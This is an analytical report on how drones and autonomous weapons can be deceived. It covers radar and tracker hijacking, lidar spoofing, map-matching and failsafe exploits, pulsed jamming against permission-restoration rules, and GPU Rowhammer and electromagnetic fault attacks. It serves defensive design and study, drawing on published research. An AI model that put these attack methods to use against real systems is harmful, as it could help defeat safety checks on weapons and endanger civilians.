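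The transmitter can also pull an existing track away from the aircraft. A tracking radar examines only a short interval, called the range gate, around the predicted delay of the next echo. The transmitter first sends a strong copy that coincides with the real echo, then gradually increases the copy's delay, and the gate follows the stronger signal. If the delay grows by one microsecond a second for four seconds, the gate ends up 600 metres beyond the aircraft. When the transmitter then stops, the gate contains no echo, and the radar's stored speed for the aircraft is wrong by 150 metres per second. If the radar continues predicting from that speed for three more seconds, the range error exceeds a kilometre.

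False echoes leave phantom tracks in a radar's memory. A jammer that pulls the radar's tracking gate off a real target gives that target's track a false position and speed, but the track keeps its number and any label an operator gave it. If the radar shares its tracks with other units, the error may spread, and each unit then holds its own copy until its software deletes it.

One textbook defence compares two measurements of a target's speed, one calculated from its changing distance and the other from the Doppler shift, the change in frequency that motion causes. In the example, the two would differ by 150 metres per second. A more capable transmitter shifts the frequency of its copies to match the false motion, so a disagreement reveals deception but agreement doesn't rule it out. The physics is well established, but how well these methods work against particular modern radars is mostly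 secret.

### Patches, footsteps and an umbrella

Jia and colleagues tested their hijacking method on 20 driving clips, hand-picked from 100 random ones. With full knowledge of the recognition model, they altered the pixels in a small patch on the back of a vehicle. Altering three frames separated the vehicle from its track in nearly every clip, whereas an attack that only hid the vehicle for three frames worked at most a quarter of the time. One altered frame was enough in 30 or 50 per cent of cases, depending on the noise level set in the tracking filter. The team used only recorded video, without printing a patch or driving a car, and inferred the crashes it warned about.

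Muller, Man and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Hijacking Attacks against Object Trackers*, also tested their attack in the physical world and reported that it succeeded 92 per cent of the time, within 0.3 to 3 seconds. The attack projects a pattern onto a surface, needs a dark setting, and works on trackers that follow one object at a time.

Much of the work that followed those two studies was tested on recorded video or in simulators. A table in *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists seven attacks on trackers from 2020 to 2025 and gives one of these two as the test material for each. However, the table classes one attack as digital even though its inventors also tried it with real people.

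That attack needs no false image at all. Wang, Man and colleagues (2025), in *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory*, studied a person, A, who changes speed abruptly close to another person, B. The filter expects steady motion, so its prediction for A lands near B. Because the software minimises the total mismatch, it swaps the two tracks when

mismatch(A, track B) + mismatch(B, track A) < mismatch(A, track A) + mismatch(B, track B)

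If the swapped pairs score 0.3 and 0.4 and the correct pairs score 0.6 and 0.5, the swap wins by 0.7 to 1.1.

In a driving simulator, a computer-controlled walker achieved this every time against the tracker the team had designed its path for, and up to 93 per cent of the time against five others. People who followed a simple movement rule succeeded in at most 45 per cent of real-world trials. In those trials, the researchers counted a success if either person's number passed to the other.

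The lower figure applies to a human adversary, and it is still worrying for a military user. If an operator has marked track 7 as hostile and that number passes to a bus, the bus is now marked as hostile. Authenticating the camera's data would not help, since every picture is genuine. Software that also compares appearance should distinguish a truck from a bus more easily than two trucks of the same model, although three of the six trackers in the study already compared appearance.

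*FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments with real drones that follow a person. Such a drone stores the size of the box its tracker first draws around the person, then flies forwards or backwards to keep that size constant. Apparent width is inversely proportional to distance, so if the tracker settles on an area half as wide as the person, the drone halves its distance to restore the stored size. The researchers printed patterns on umbrellas that made trackers settle on a smaller area.

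They first attacked trackers whose internal workings they knew. For safety, they carried the drone by hand rather than flying it. Their two most elaborate patterns brought the drone within half a metre in every trial. They also report 100 per cent success at reaching the 9-metre range of a net gun, but that means less because some trials started only 6 metres away.

The team then flew three commercial drone models ten times each, without knowing how their software worked. The DJI Mini 4 Pro started 12 metres away. It came within 9 metres in six flights and within 6 metres in three, and never collided. The smaller DJI Neo and HoverAir X1, which normally follow at about 2 metres, collided in six and eight flights respectively. Only one of the umbrellas fooled all three models. The team suspects that the larger drone checks the state of its tracker and that the two smaller ones don't.

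These flights are good evidence that products on sale have the weakness, but they provide little evidence about Plover, which would watch a truck from hundreds of metres away. At that distance, an umbrella fills only a few pixels.

Xie and colleagues also tested defences. One program, which checks whether a tracked box moves like a person, raised an alarm in 61 per cent of cases under the original attack, but in only 3 per cent after the researchers redesigned the pattern to evade it. A stricter program that also examines body posture caught 52 per cent of the redesigned attacks, but an ordinary umbrella set it off 66 per cent of the time.

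### False and missing laser points

A lidar measures distance with laser pulses and builds a cloud of points from the returns. An attacker who aims a laser at the sensor can add false points or suppress real ones. In 2019 Yulong Cao and colleagues measured which false points they could inject into a real lidar, then added similar points to sensor data for Apollo, the self-driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. About 75 per cent of their attempts produced a false obstacle, and the obstacle made a simulated car brake.

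In 2025, Takami Sato and colleagues tested a system in real driving that finds a passing car's lidar and keeps a laser aimed at it. They attacked from up to 110 metres away and at car speeds of up to 60 kilometres per hour, and removed an object from the lidar's view in at least 96 per cent of attempts. This is much stronger evidence than the 2019 simulation. However, the attack only makes points disappear, and an obstacle that already has a track stays in memory for a while after its points vanish, so the laser must stay on target for longer than that.

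### How one bad match bends a map

A drone without a map can build one as it flies. The software picks out distinctive points in the camera pictures or lidar scans, such as the corner of a roof, and calculates from their apparent movement how far the drone has travelled. Small errors add up. When the software recognises a place it has seen before, it adds the match to the map as a new measurement and adjusts the whole route to fit. This usually removes most of the accumulated error, but a false match badly distorts both the route and the map.

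Imagine that Plover flies 1,000 metres in a straight line, which the software stores as ten legs of 100 metres, each with a typical error of 1 metre. At the end it sees a bridge just like the one at the start and concludes that it is back where it began, again with a typical error of 1 metre. The software then looks for the leg length d that minimises the sum of the squared errors:

10 × (d − 100)² + (10 × d)²

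The first term is the disagreement with the ten measured legs, and the second is the disagreement with the false match. The minimum is at d = 9.1 metres, so one wrong match shrinks a kilometre of map to 91 metres and shifts the mapped positions of the hills and buildings along the route.

The software crushes the map because it squares each error. Leaving the map straight would give a penalty of 1,000² = 1,000,000, while crushing it gives only about 91,000 because the error is divided among all ten legs. A robust method caps the penalty from any single match. With a cap of 9, the penalty for an error of three spreads, the straight map's penalty is only 9, so the software keeps it.

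A gate on each match would work here as well. Ten legs with errors of 1 metre give a typical error of about 3 metres over the whole route, so the gate would reject a match that implies an error of 1,000 metres. Some programs also compare the matches with each other and keep the largest group that agrees.

All these methods assume that false matches are either rare or inconsistent with one another. But a row of identical greenhouses can produce many false matches that agree, and so could an enemy who reproduced a pattern of landmarks. After a long flight, accumulated errors may be so large that a gate rejects the genuine match that would have corrected them, just as it can reject a true satellite position.

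### Susanin and the stored picture of the ground

A drone can instead be loaded with pictures of its route before launch and match them to the ground below. Russia began deploying an updated version of its jet-powered Geran-4 attack drone in the autumn of 2026, and Ukrainian military intelligence found such a system on it, called Susanin. Interfax-Ukraine's *GUR publishes data on new modification of Russian Geran-4 UAVs* reports that Susanin compares the view from an optical sensor with reference images in the computer's memory, and works alongside satellite navigation and motion sensors. The K5 version of the larger Geran-5 has a similar system.

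The module's name is probably a joke. Centrum.cz's *Kyjev shání výrobce ruského modulu Susanin* explains that in Russian legend Ivan Susanin led Polish soldiers into a swamp, and that people use his name for anyone who points the wrong way. According to the same article, the intelligence service asked the public for the module's manufacturer and technical parameters in its entry of 5 October 2026. Nobody outside Russia seems to have published measurements of the module's accuracy.

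The comparison works like sliding a small photograph across a large one to find where they match best. Susanin's exact method isn't public, but a common scoring method first subtracts each picture's average brightness, so a uniformly darker day makes no difference. Fresh snow, burnt fields and shadows that point another way still lower the score at the correct place, so a wrong place may score higher.

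UNN's *How the Russians made their "Gerans" even more dangerous* lists lighting, season and shadow length among the influences on accuracy, and describes the system as a backup that performs noticeably worse at night. Fakti.bg's *New Russian technology poses a serious challenge for Ukraine* lists bad weather, changed terrain and poor stored images as further limits. The drones cross much of Ukraine at an altitude of 5 to 8 kilometres, where cloud will often hide the ground from an ordinary camera.

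Navigating by pictures is attractive because there is no satellite signal to imitate. Centrum.cz cites a Reuters report from April 2026 that Ukrainian electronic warfare neutralised nearly half of the Shahed-type drones on some nights. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, says that Susanin is one reason why some now reach Kyiv. That is plausible but hard to check, since a drone with good motion sensors might also find a target as large as a city. Russia is also still investing in satellite navigation. In UA.News' *Russia has equipped the Geran-4 and Geran-5 with electronic warfare-resistant navigation systems*, Beskrestnov describes new satellite antennas for the Shaheds with 32 elements in place of 16, which suggests that pictures alone are not enough.

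None of these reports describes anyone misleading such a drone with a false scene. Smoke could hide the ground, but a convincing imitation of another place would have to cover everything the camera sees, which is a large area from several kilometres up. The stored pictures are an easier target, because anyone who can shift or replace them can move the drone's position estimate without changing anything on the ground. The pictures therefore need the same protection against tampering as the mission file. Even pictures nobody has tampered with can mislead the drone if they are out of date. Beskrestnov says that ordinary Google satellite images are good enough for basic navigation, but such images may predate months of shelling.

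Neural networks can also do the matching. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes the Ghost Dragon, a quadcopter whose network compares landmarks in the camera view with stored satellite images. A network may cope better with changed shadows, but the umbrella experiments are a reason to also test it against patterns designed to fool it.

### Predictions that start from a false observation

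A tracker predicts that a truck will keep its present speed. A world model is a program that makes broader predictions, having learned from data how its surroundings change and what each possible action would lead to. A drone with a world model compresses its observations into an internal description of the scene, predicts several possible futures from it, scores them and takes the action that leads to the best one. If a false lidar obstacle or a displaced track enters that description, every predicted future starts from the error.

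Small errors can then grow. If each predicted step enlarged the error by 10 per cent, a 1-metre error would become 6.7 metres after 20 steps. The drone might reject a safe route because of a phantom obstacle, or choose a dangerous one because a real obstacle was missing. Liu, Chen and colleagues are particularly concerned about world models that serve as safety checkers (*Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI*, 2026). A checker that starts from a false scene can approve a collision with high confidence, and if it shares its sensors with the planner, both will make the same mistake.

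The error can also persist after the flight. Some systems store their experience and learn from it later, and some use a world model to generate artificial training data. Liu and colleagues warn that one corrupted generator could spread errors to many models that were never exposed to the original attack.

Solid evidence supports the individual components of these attacks. Experimenters have deceived cameras, lidars and trackers, and others have planted false examples in training data. Liu and colleagues describe the research on world models themselves as scattered across separate fields, and much of their survey extends attacks on related systems, such as image classifiers and video generators, to world models by argument rather than experiment. A false observation almost certainly corrupts the predictions built on it. Experiments on complete vehicles are needed to show how far the error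 spreads before the next accurate observation corrects it, and for military systems the answer is still conjecture.

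## False commands, operating modes and permission to act

An adversary can redirect a drone by blocking a signal, because the drone then follows its stored rules for signal loss. This does not require giving the drone a false position or a false target.

### A drone's modes as a state machine

Engineers describe this logic as a state machine, which is a fixed list of modes and the events that move the system between them. Plover's state machine is simplified and modelled on PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*.

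| Current mode | Event | Next mode |
|---|---|---|
| Mission | The ground link goes silent for longer than the timeout | Hold |
| Hold | The link returns before a set delay ends | Mission |
| Hold | The delay ends and the link is still silent | Return |
| Return | The link comes back | Return, until the operator picks another mode |
| Mission or return | The position estimate becomes invalid | Land, or simply descend if no estimate is left |
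| Any | A valid operator command arrives | The mode that the operator chose |

The hold gives the operator time to notice the problem and override the reaction. PX4 documents the two recovery rules in the table for faults in satellite reception, and the example applies them to the radio link. The mission resumes if the fault clears during the hold, but a return that has already begun continues. If several faults occur together, PX4 takes the most severe of the reactions the crew has set, so an attacker who can cause two faults gets the more severe of the two reactions.

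These attacks can work even when the firmware is genuine and every transition works as designed, because the attacker supplies only the event that triggers the transition. *Cyber-Physical Attacks on UAS Networks* (2017) pointed out that automatic fault handling gives an adversary another way to attack. If a drone hovers whenever it loses its link, jamming can hold it still while somebody shoots it down or captures it. The paper's more severe example is a military drone that destroys itself when it detects capture, which an attacker could trigger with false sensor data.

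Attackers can exploit geographic boundaries in a similar way. *Tractor Beam* (Noh, Kwon and colleagues, 2019) reports that in 2015 Huang and Yang made a DJI drone land by sending it a false satellite position inside a no-fly zone. PX4 can also land or shut down its controls when the drone crosses a boundary, although the shutdown is off by default because it is dangerous.

### What happens when the signal returns

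The rule for leaving an emergency mode matters as much as the rule for entering it. Noh and colleagues tested this on four consumer drones by overpowering the real satellite signal with a false one. All four lost satellite reception at first and hovered without it, but they behaved differently from one another once their receivers accepted the false signal.

The DJI Phantom 3 and Phantom 4 went back to hovering by satellite position. A drone in that mode corrects any apparent drift, so a false drift to the east makes it fly west. The Phantom 4 also used GLONASS, the Russian satellite system, so the team had to interfere with that too before the drone accepted the false GPS signal. The Parrot Bebop 2 resumed its planned route after about a minute and steered by the false position. The 3DR Solo stayed in its emergency mode until a pilot intervened, so an attacker could steer it only with a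 false signal subtle enough not to trigger that mode.

In field experiments and software simulations, the researchers steered all four drone models to within 20 degrees of the chosen direction, and three of them to within 10 degrees. The drones are old consumer products, and the researchers assumed the attacker could detect each drone and had studied its model in advance. The study still identifies a general design fault. Manufacturers wrote the recovery procedure for drones that lose the signal between tall buildings and did not consider that the returning signal might be false.

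Radio links raise the same problem. ArduPilot's *Radio Failsafe* describes a cautious rule under which helicopters and multi-rotor drones stay in the emergency mode after the link returns. To resume the earlier mode, the pilot must move the mode switch to another position and back.

Betaflight's *Failsafe*, the documentation of an open-source flight program popular with drone racers, describes two rules for returning control to the pilot after the signal is lost. In the first 1.5 seconds after the last good message, any valid data restore control immediately. After that, the signal must stay good for half a second, and if the drone is flying itself home, the pilot must also move the sticks. According to the documentation, the delay is there because some radio links are erratic as they recover. Half a second may be enough for that, but an enemy can easily pause the jamming for that long. With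 the default settings, Betaflight also stops the motors after 1.5 seconds without a signal, so even a short burst of jamming can bring the drone down.

### One officer's account from Ukraine

A Ukrainian officer says his unit exploits such rules in combat. He runs electronic warfare for the 112th Separate Territorial Defense Brigade, and the Kyiv Independent's *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* identifies him only by his call sign, "Secret". He says some Russian drones fly on when his unit jams them, while others turn back towards the last place where they had a stable signal, then head for their target again when the jamming stops. The unit switches its jamming on and off so that these drones fly back and forth over the same area until they run out of fuel.

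A drone like Plover, flying at 20 metres per second, retreats 1,200 metres during a minute of jamming and advances 1,200 metres during a minute with the jammer off. It makes no progress, and the jammer transmits only half the time. ArduPilot's rule would break this cycle, since the drone would keep flying home after the first burst. The mission would still fail, but the owner would probably get the aircraft back.

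Secret also says his unit used to send false commands while pretending to be the operator. One was a command for a drone to reconnect to its controller. The drone disconnected, failed to reconnect and fell to the ground. A safer design would keep the old connection until the new one worked.

Both stories rest on this one officer's account. He does not name a drone model or say how often either method succeeded, and the article cites no flight log or second witness. He did show the reporter a map of Russian flight paths before and after his unit deployed its equipment, but drones avoiding a jammed area would not be evidence of either method. The on-off method is still believable because it needs only a recovery rule of a kind described in public documentation for civilian autopilots. It may not work for long, though, because Secret says a change in Russian programming or hardware can overnight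 leave his unit unable to bring down a drone.

Message authentication would stop the false command but not the jamming. *CVE-2026-1579* (2026), a warning from Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, explains that MAVLink does not require authentication by default, so many drones may lack it. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had received no reports of anyone publicly exploiting that weakness, and Secret's account does not indicate that the Russian drones used MAVLink.

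### Withdraw permission at once, restore it slowly

The same recovery problem is more serious when the stored rule controls a weapon. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, discussed it in an August 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. He writes that legal authority stays with commanders, but that every autonomous weapon also has a current set of permissions, which he calls its "permission state".

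His example is a loitering munition, a weapon that circles over an area until it finds a target. It loses its data link, its satellite position becomes unreliable and smoke obscures its view, so the software correctly withdraws permission to attack. Then the weapon receives a clean position, or the link returns for a moment. If the software restores permission as readily as it withdrew it, one good reading can return the weapon to full authority.

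Oktenli recommends different rules for withdrawing and restoring permission to act: "Contract immediately, but recover deliberately." If any mandatory condition fails, the system should lose permission at once. Restoring it should require sustained valid evidence, independent confirmation, fresh operator input or some combination of these. Engineers use a similar asymmetry, called hysteresis, in thermostats. A heater that comes on at 19 degrees and goes off at 21 doesn't switch rapidly on and off around 20.

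He adds that designers should specify in advance what evidence each action needs, and that testers should attack the recovery rule itself, for instance with pulsed interference. He argues that his rule fits existing US policy because, under DoD Directive 3000.09, a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within its limits should already stop or seek operator input.

The restored permission should also still depend on the evidence that justified it. Suppose Plover has permission to send a truck's coordinates to an artillery unit, but jamming cuts the link for ten minutes. When the link returns, the truck may have left and a bus may be in its place. The software should check the target again before it sends anything.

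This part of the proposal is hard to build. A camera produces a new picture many times a second, so a permission that expired with every change in the data would be useless. Designers must decide how much change to tolerate, and an attacker can try to stay within that tolerance, as a patient spoofer stays inside a filter's gate. Tying the permission to a track number is not enough either, because the number can pass to another object, as it did in the tracking experiments, and the permission would pass with it.

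Oktenli's article is an argument and contains no test results. Oktenli (2026) separately published a drone simulation with data from 250 runs, but he was testing his own design, so it isn't independent evidence.

### Testing the rule against pulsed jamming

Slow recovery from jamming has both a benefit and a drawback. Suppose a weapon checks its data ten times a second and an enemy repeatedly jams it for 8 seconds, then stops for 2. If one good sample restores permission to act, the weapon regains it within a tenth of a second of the start of each pause and keeps it for almost 2 seconds. The enemy chooses when the pauses come and could time one for when a decoy is in view.

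If the rule requires 10 seconds of uninterrupted clean data, the weapon never regains permission under this pattern. But the enemy can get the same result with a 1-second pulse every 10 seconds, because the longest clean stretch is then 9 seconds. The jammer would transmit only 10% of the time.

| Needed to restore permission | Permission under 8 s on, 2 s off | Permission under a 1 s pulse every 10 s | Jamming time needed to block permission completely with 1 s pulses |
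|---|---|---|---|
| One good sample | Almost 2 s in every 10 | Almost 9 s in every 10 | All the time |
| 3 s of clean data | Never | 6 s in every 10 | About 25% |
| 10 s of clean data | Never | Never | About 9% |

Oktenli observes that intermittent interference can take fewer resources than continuous jamming and be harder to locate. He gives this as a reason to distrust a single good sample, but it is also a weakness of his own rule, because the longer the required clean period, the less an enemy has to transmit. Withdrawing permission after one bad sample makes this worse, since a pulse of a tenth of a second every 10 seconds, or 1 per cent of the time, is enough to keep it withdrawn. Waiting for several bad samples would force the enemy to transmit more, but the weapon could act on bad data in the meantime.

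A designer could instead count clean data over a longer period, and restore permission when the current sample is good and at least 20 of the last 25 seconds were clean. The pattern of 8 seconds on and 2 off never leaves more than 6 clean seconds in 25, so it still blocks permission. The 1-second pulse leaves at least 22, so permission returns right after each pulse. To block permission completely with 1-second pulses, the enemy would have to jam for more than a fifth of the time, up from 9 per cent. But no choice of numbers removes the trade-off between restoring permission too easily and letting the enemy block it with little jamming. Oktenli declines to prescribe one figure, because a short-range defence against a mass attack needs a different rule from a munition flying near civilians.

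Waiting alone also does not protect against a good spoofer, because a slow drift that passes the filter's gate would count as clean data for as long as the enemy kept transmitting. Independent confirmation, such as a camera match to a stored map, therefore matters more than the length of the wait.

### Would jamming create a safe area?

If jamming takes away a weapon's permission to attack, an enemy can jam continuously and make the area around the jammer a sanctuary. Oktenli raises this objection himself and replies that leaving the weapon with full authority would not defeat the jamming, because the weapon would still have bad data and would be free to act on it.

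He proposes that designers plan a minimum set of lesser permissions that survive the loss of good data. A weapon that may no longer attack might still navigate, observe, keep a track, relay data or go to a safe area. For Plover, the plan could look like this:

| Action | Satellite position in doubt | Ground link lost |
|---|---|---|
| Stay level and hold height | Allowed | Allowed |
| Photograph the crossing | Allowed, with the location marked as doubtful | Allowed, with the pictures stored on board |
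| Return home | Allowed if the camera can match the ground to the map | Allowed |
| Send a truck's coordinates to artillery | Withdrawn | Withdrawn until the link returns and a new check succeeds |

This answers only part of the objection. Plover can still bring back pictures, but the trucks beside the jammer are safe from the artillery for as long as Plover is the only source of their coordinates. Oktenli would let a weapon keep attacking some classes of target if several independent sensors on board agreed. Jamming would then protect fewer targets, but it would mean trusting those sensors without an operator. The remaining permissions also need protection, since returning home is safe only if the stored home position is correct.

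Some of Russia's Geran attack drones, by contrast, can guide themselves to a target once a pilot has selected it, even if jamming cuts the link, the Kyiv Independent reports. Jamming the link at that point doesn't protect the target, but it does prevent the pilot from calling off the attack. The drone then depends on its stored track to strike the right object.

### False reports within a group

Drones that work together can confirm one another's observations, but they can also spread an error. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025), a paper on automated threat analysis, includes an attack that alters the position messages between drones, so that the whole group loses coordination and reaches a rescue site late. The paper rates the attack as highly feasible, but the attack comes from a diagram of possible attacks, not from an experiment.

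A false report can also change the mode of a single drone. PX4 has an optional function that reacts to position reports from other aircraft and can be set to make the drone return, land or end its flight. If the drone accepts a report of an aircraft that isn't there, it may abandon its mission even though its own sensors are working properly.

The effect of one false report depends on how the group combines its data. Suppose five drones fly in formation and calculate the group's centre from their reported distances along the route. Four report 998, 1,000, 1,001 and 1,002 metres. The fifth is at 999 metres but reports 1,100. If the drones use the average, the calculated centre moves from 1,000 to about 1,020 metres, and the whole formation shifts by about 20 metres. If they use the median, the middle value, the centre moves only to 1,001 metres. The median stays within the range of the honest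 reports as long as no more than two of the five are false.

Repetition can defeat this protection. If one drone reports a false truck and two others pass the report on as their own, a fourth drone appears to have three independent confirmations. A rule like Oktenli's might then restore a permission because of a single error. To prevent this, each report should carry a record of the observation's source, and the software should count each original observation only once. Message authentication can protect that record from outsiders, but not from a mistaken member of the group.

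Groups of drones that choose and attack targets together may make this a larger problem. A radio specialist in Ukrainian military intelligence told the Kyiv Independent that such swarms worry him most, but he was describing a future danger. How often false data would spread through a real military swarm is still conjecture.

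## Hardware faults and altered files

A drone that receives genuine signals and commands can still go wrong if an attacker has changed the numbers in its memory. The attacker can do this by disturbing the hardware while it runs or by editing a file before the drone loads it.

### What one changed bit does

A computer stores each number as a row of bits, and the damage from one changed bit depends on its place in the row. The common 32-bit format for fractions uses one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent, which sets the scale, and 23 for the digits. For a positive number,

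value = digits × 2^(exponent − 127)

The number 0.5 is stored with digits of 1 and an exponent of 126, which is 01111110 in binary. Flipping the first bit of the exponent changes it to 254 and the number to 2^127, or about 1.7 × 10^38. Flipping the last bit of the digits changes 0.5 to 0.50000006, which makes no practical difference.

Models on small computers often store their weights as 8-bit whole numbers from −128 to 127, in which the first bit counts for −128. The weight 5 is 00000101, and if its first bit flips it becomes 10000101, or −128 + 5 = −123. The model multiplies the stored number by a fixed scale, say 0.01, so the weight moves from 0.05 to −1.23. A model that adds up hundreds of such terms can often tolerate an error this large, but not one of around 10^38, which a single flipped bit can cause in a 32-bit floating-point weight.

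*Bit-Flip Attack* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) showed in simulation that a few well-chosen flips can still ruin an 8-bit model. The attack program estimates how much each flip would raise the model's error on some sample images. It tries the most promising bit in each layer, keeps the flip that does the most harm, and repeats the search. On ResNet-18, a widely used image classifier, 13 flips among 93 million bits cut accuracy from 69.8 per cent to 0.1 per cent, which is no better than guessing among 1,000 categories. A hundred random flips lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The simulated attacker knew every weight and could flip any bit, but real memory chips do not let an attacker flip every bit.

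### Rowhammer on graphics cards

DRAM, the main memory of most computers, stores each bit as a small electric charge. The charge leaks away, so the chip refreshes every row of bits many times a second. Repeatedly opening one row makes the charge in neighbouring rows leak faster, and a bit flips if it loses enough charge before its next refresh. Rowhammer attacks exploit this effect.

The attacker needs only a program that keeps reading its own part of the memory, but the chip limits which bits can flip. *DeepHammer* (2020) therefore checks each harmful flip against a profile of the victim's memory. It skips the flip unless an available location has a weak bit in the right position that flips in the right direction.

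In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) produced the first such flips in the memory of a separate graphics card, the kind of processor that runs most large models. They found eight weak bits in the part of an NVIDIA A6000's memory that they tested, and used four of them, one at a time, against five image classifiers with 16-bit weights. Two of the four hit the top exponent bit, where a flip turns 0.5 into 32,768, and ruined every model. ResNet50, for example, fell from 80.26 per cent accuracy to 0.02 per cent. The other two hit bits that store a number's digits and changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. These are the worst results from 50 attempts on each model, each targeting a different weight.

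The attacking program needed only ordinary user rights, but it had to run on the same card as the victim's model, as can happen when cloud customers share one. The victim's software also had to immediately reuse freed memory so that the attacker could place the model's weights on a bit prone to flipping. Memory error correction had to be off. The team found no bit flips on two other NVIDIA cards, the A100 and the RTX 3080.

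Later attacks went beyond model weights. *GPUBreach* (2026) corrupts a graphics card's page tables, which record where each program's data are stored in memory. An ordinary program can then read and write anything on the card, tamper with code unnoticed and take control of the host computer. The attack works even when the computer restricts which parts of main memory the card may reach. Another attack, GeForge, needs that restriction switched off, according to heise online's article on GPUBreach.

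*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that causes far more bit flips than earlier ones. Memory chips guard against flips by detecting rows that a program opens unusually often and refreshing the neighbouring rows. Earlier attacks on graphics cards hid the rows used to cause flips among decoys, but opened all of them equally often. The new attack opens the rows that cause flips far more often than the decoys. The table gives the flip counts that Lin and colleagues compiled for the A6000 by scaling up from small samples of memory.

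| Attack | Flips per gigabyte | Result | Works with error correction on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | Ruined image classifiers | No |
| GeForge | 18 | Control of the host computer | No |
| GPUBreach | 45 | Control of the host computer | No |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | Extra privileges, though accounts differ on how far they reach | No |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | Crashes and extra privileges | Yes |

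### How error-correcting memory works, and how it fails

Error-correcting memory stores check bits beside the data. A small version could protect four data bits with three group checks, each recording whether its group contains an odd or even number of ones. Check A covers bits 1, 2 and 4, check B covers bits 1, 3 and 4, and check C covers bits 2, 3 and 4. An overall check covers all the data bits and the group checks. When the memory reads the data, it recalculates the checks and compares them with the stored ones.

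| Data bits that flipped | A | B | C | Overall | What the memory does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fails | Fails | Passes | Fails | Corrects bit 1, the only data bit in A and B but not C |
| 1 and 2 | Passes | Fails | Fails | Passes | Reports an error that it cannot correct |
| 1, 2 and 3 | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails | Treats the overall check bit as the faulty one and releases false data |

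With three flips, each group contains two changed bits, so every check still passes. The A6000 appears to use one check byte for every 16 bytes of data, with the same limits. It corrects one flip, detects two, and may miss or wrongly "correct" three or more.

Error correction was a good defence while flips were rare, because two seldom fell in the same 16-byte block. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar recommended it in 2025, although it slowed machine-learning programs by 3 to 10 per cent. NVIDIA also recommends it. The 2026 attack produces enough flips to overwhelm it. In samples from four card models with error correction off, Lin and colleagues found 387 blocks with two flips and two blocks with three. With error correction on, they caused about one uncorrectable error an hour on the A6000, and each error disabled the card until it was reset.

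They also found that the system takes about 10 milliseconds to stop the program after detecting a double error. The attacking program can use the corrupted data in that time, which was enough to gain extra privileges. Error correction is still worth having because it repairs most flips and turns most of the rest into a visible crash instead of a hidden false value. But a drone still fails its mission if its recognition computer crashes over the target.

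For now, these attacks are probably a greater danger to a headquarters than to an aircraft. Plover's recognition computer does not run outsiders' programs, and an intruder who could run one there might have easier ways to change the weights. A server where several users share graphics cards is much closer to the laboratory set-up. The successful attacks in the table all used workstation cards from one NVIDIA generation, so they do not show how vulnerable a military computer would be.

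### Microwaves and sensor wiring

An attacker can also disturb a drone's circuits without running any program on it. A high-power microwave weapon drives unwanted currents through the aircraft's electronics. These may briefly disrupt the computer, force it to restart or burn out its components. The attacker cannot choose what the memory will hold afterwards. Jang, Cho and colleagues (2023), in *Paralyzing Drones via EMI Signal Injection on Sensory Communication Channels*, put the power of comparable pulse weapons at 333 megawatts to 100 gigawatts for ranges of about 100 metres. They warn that such pulses also damage other electronics nearby.

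Their own method needs much less power because it disturbs only the connection between a drone's motion sensors and its flight controller. The sensors send their readings as electrical pulses, and the controller board acts as an unintended antenna. Each board model is most sensitive to interference at a particular frequency. Transmitting at that frequency corrupts the readings regardless of which sensor the drone carries, and the controller then sends erratic commands to the motors.

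The distances in the experiment were short. A home-built drone hovering on a safety frame lost control at 0.44 metres and at 2.4 metres. The attack on the Pixhawk 4, a commercial flight controller that can run PX4, required 100 watts at half a metre. The newspaper KED Global reported a crash at 10 metres in a shielded indoor facility, well beyond either distance the paper gives for its hovering tests.

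Jang and colleagues estimate that attacking a Pixhawk 4 from 100 metres would take about 148 kilowatts, but they did no long-range field test. That looks too low. The power needed rises with the square of the distance, so scaling up the measured 100 watts at half a metre gives 4 megawatts at 100 metres, 27 times their estimate. The square rule is unreliable so close to an antenna, but with a gap that large, the 148-kilowatt figure is a rough guess at best.

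The team also had trouble testing commercial drones in flight. Regulations confined the powerful transmitter to a shielded chamber, which, according to *Restrictions on EMI attacks on commercial drones*, also blocked satellite signals. The Pixhawk drone could not hover without those signals, and the DJI drone needed at least 15 metres of height.

Metal shielding protects the wiring, and aluminium foil around the control board blocked the attack in the laboratory. On a real drone, shielding can trap heat, block the radio link and disturb the compass. The attack itself does no permanent damage and does not write a value of the attacker's choosing into memory. If the transmitter stops before the drone crashes, the readings become accurate again.

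### Precise faults need close contact

To change a particular value with an electromagnetic pulse, an attacker normally holds a small coil just above the chip. Earlier work summarised in *EMMap* (2025) found that the fault changes with the coil's height and polarity, and that some regions of a chip are much more sensitive than others.

At that range, an attacker can control faults precisely. *Physical Fault Injection and Side-Channel Attacks on Mobile Devices* (2021) describes an experiment that reset data with byte-level precision while a chip was fetching them from its flash memory, and could reset an entire encryption key every time. Another experiment in the same survey corrupted both DRAM and flash memory with equipment costing about $300.

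Such faults threaten even drones with good software protection, because a pulse at the right moment may make the processor skip or miscalculate a security check. *Using Electromagnetic Fault Injection Attacks to take over drones* (Paganini, 2023) reports that the security company IOActive investigated this on a commercial drone with signed and encrypted firmware and a protected start-up, and that the method could let an attacker run any code on the drone. The method requires physical access, so an enemy could use it on a captured drone but not from a distance with a transmitter.

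No public experiment seems to have used radio to change chosen bits in a distant drone's memory chips. This would probably be hard, because the radio wave would reach billions of memory cells at once. A wave at 1 gigahertz is 30 centimetres long, while a memory cell measures far less than a thousandth of a millimetre.

In the closest result, from *Sensor Deprivation Attacks for Stealthy UAV Manipulation* (2024), Erba, Castellanos and colleagues connected a small computer to a motion sensor on a laboratory bench and aimed an antenna at the connection. The interference changed one setting in a message from the computer to the sensor, and the sensor stored the false setting, an instruction to stop measuring. Unlike garbled readings, a false setting stays in force after the transmitter is switched off.

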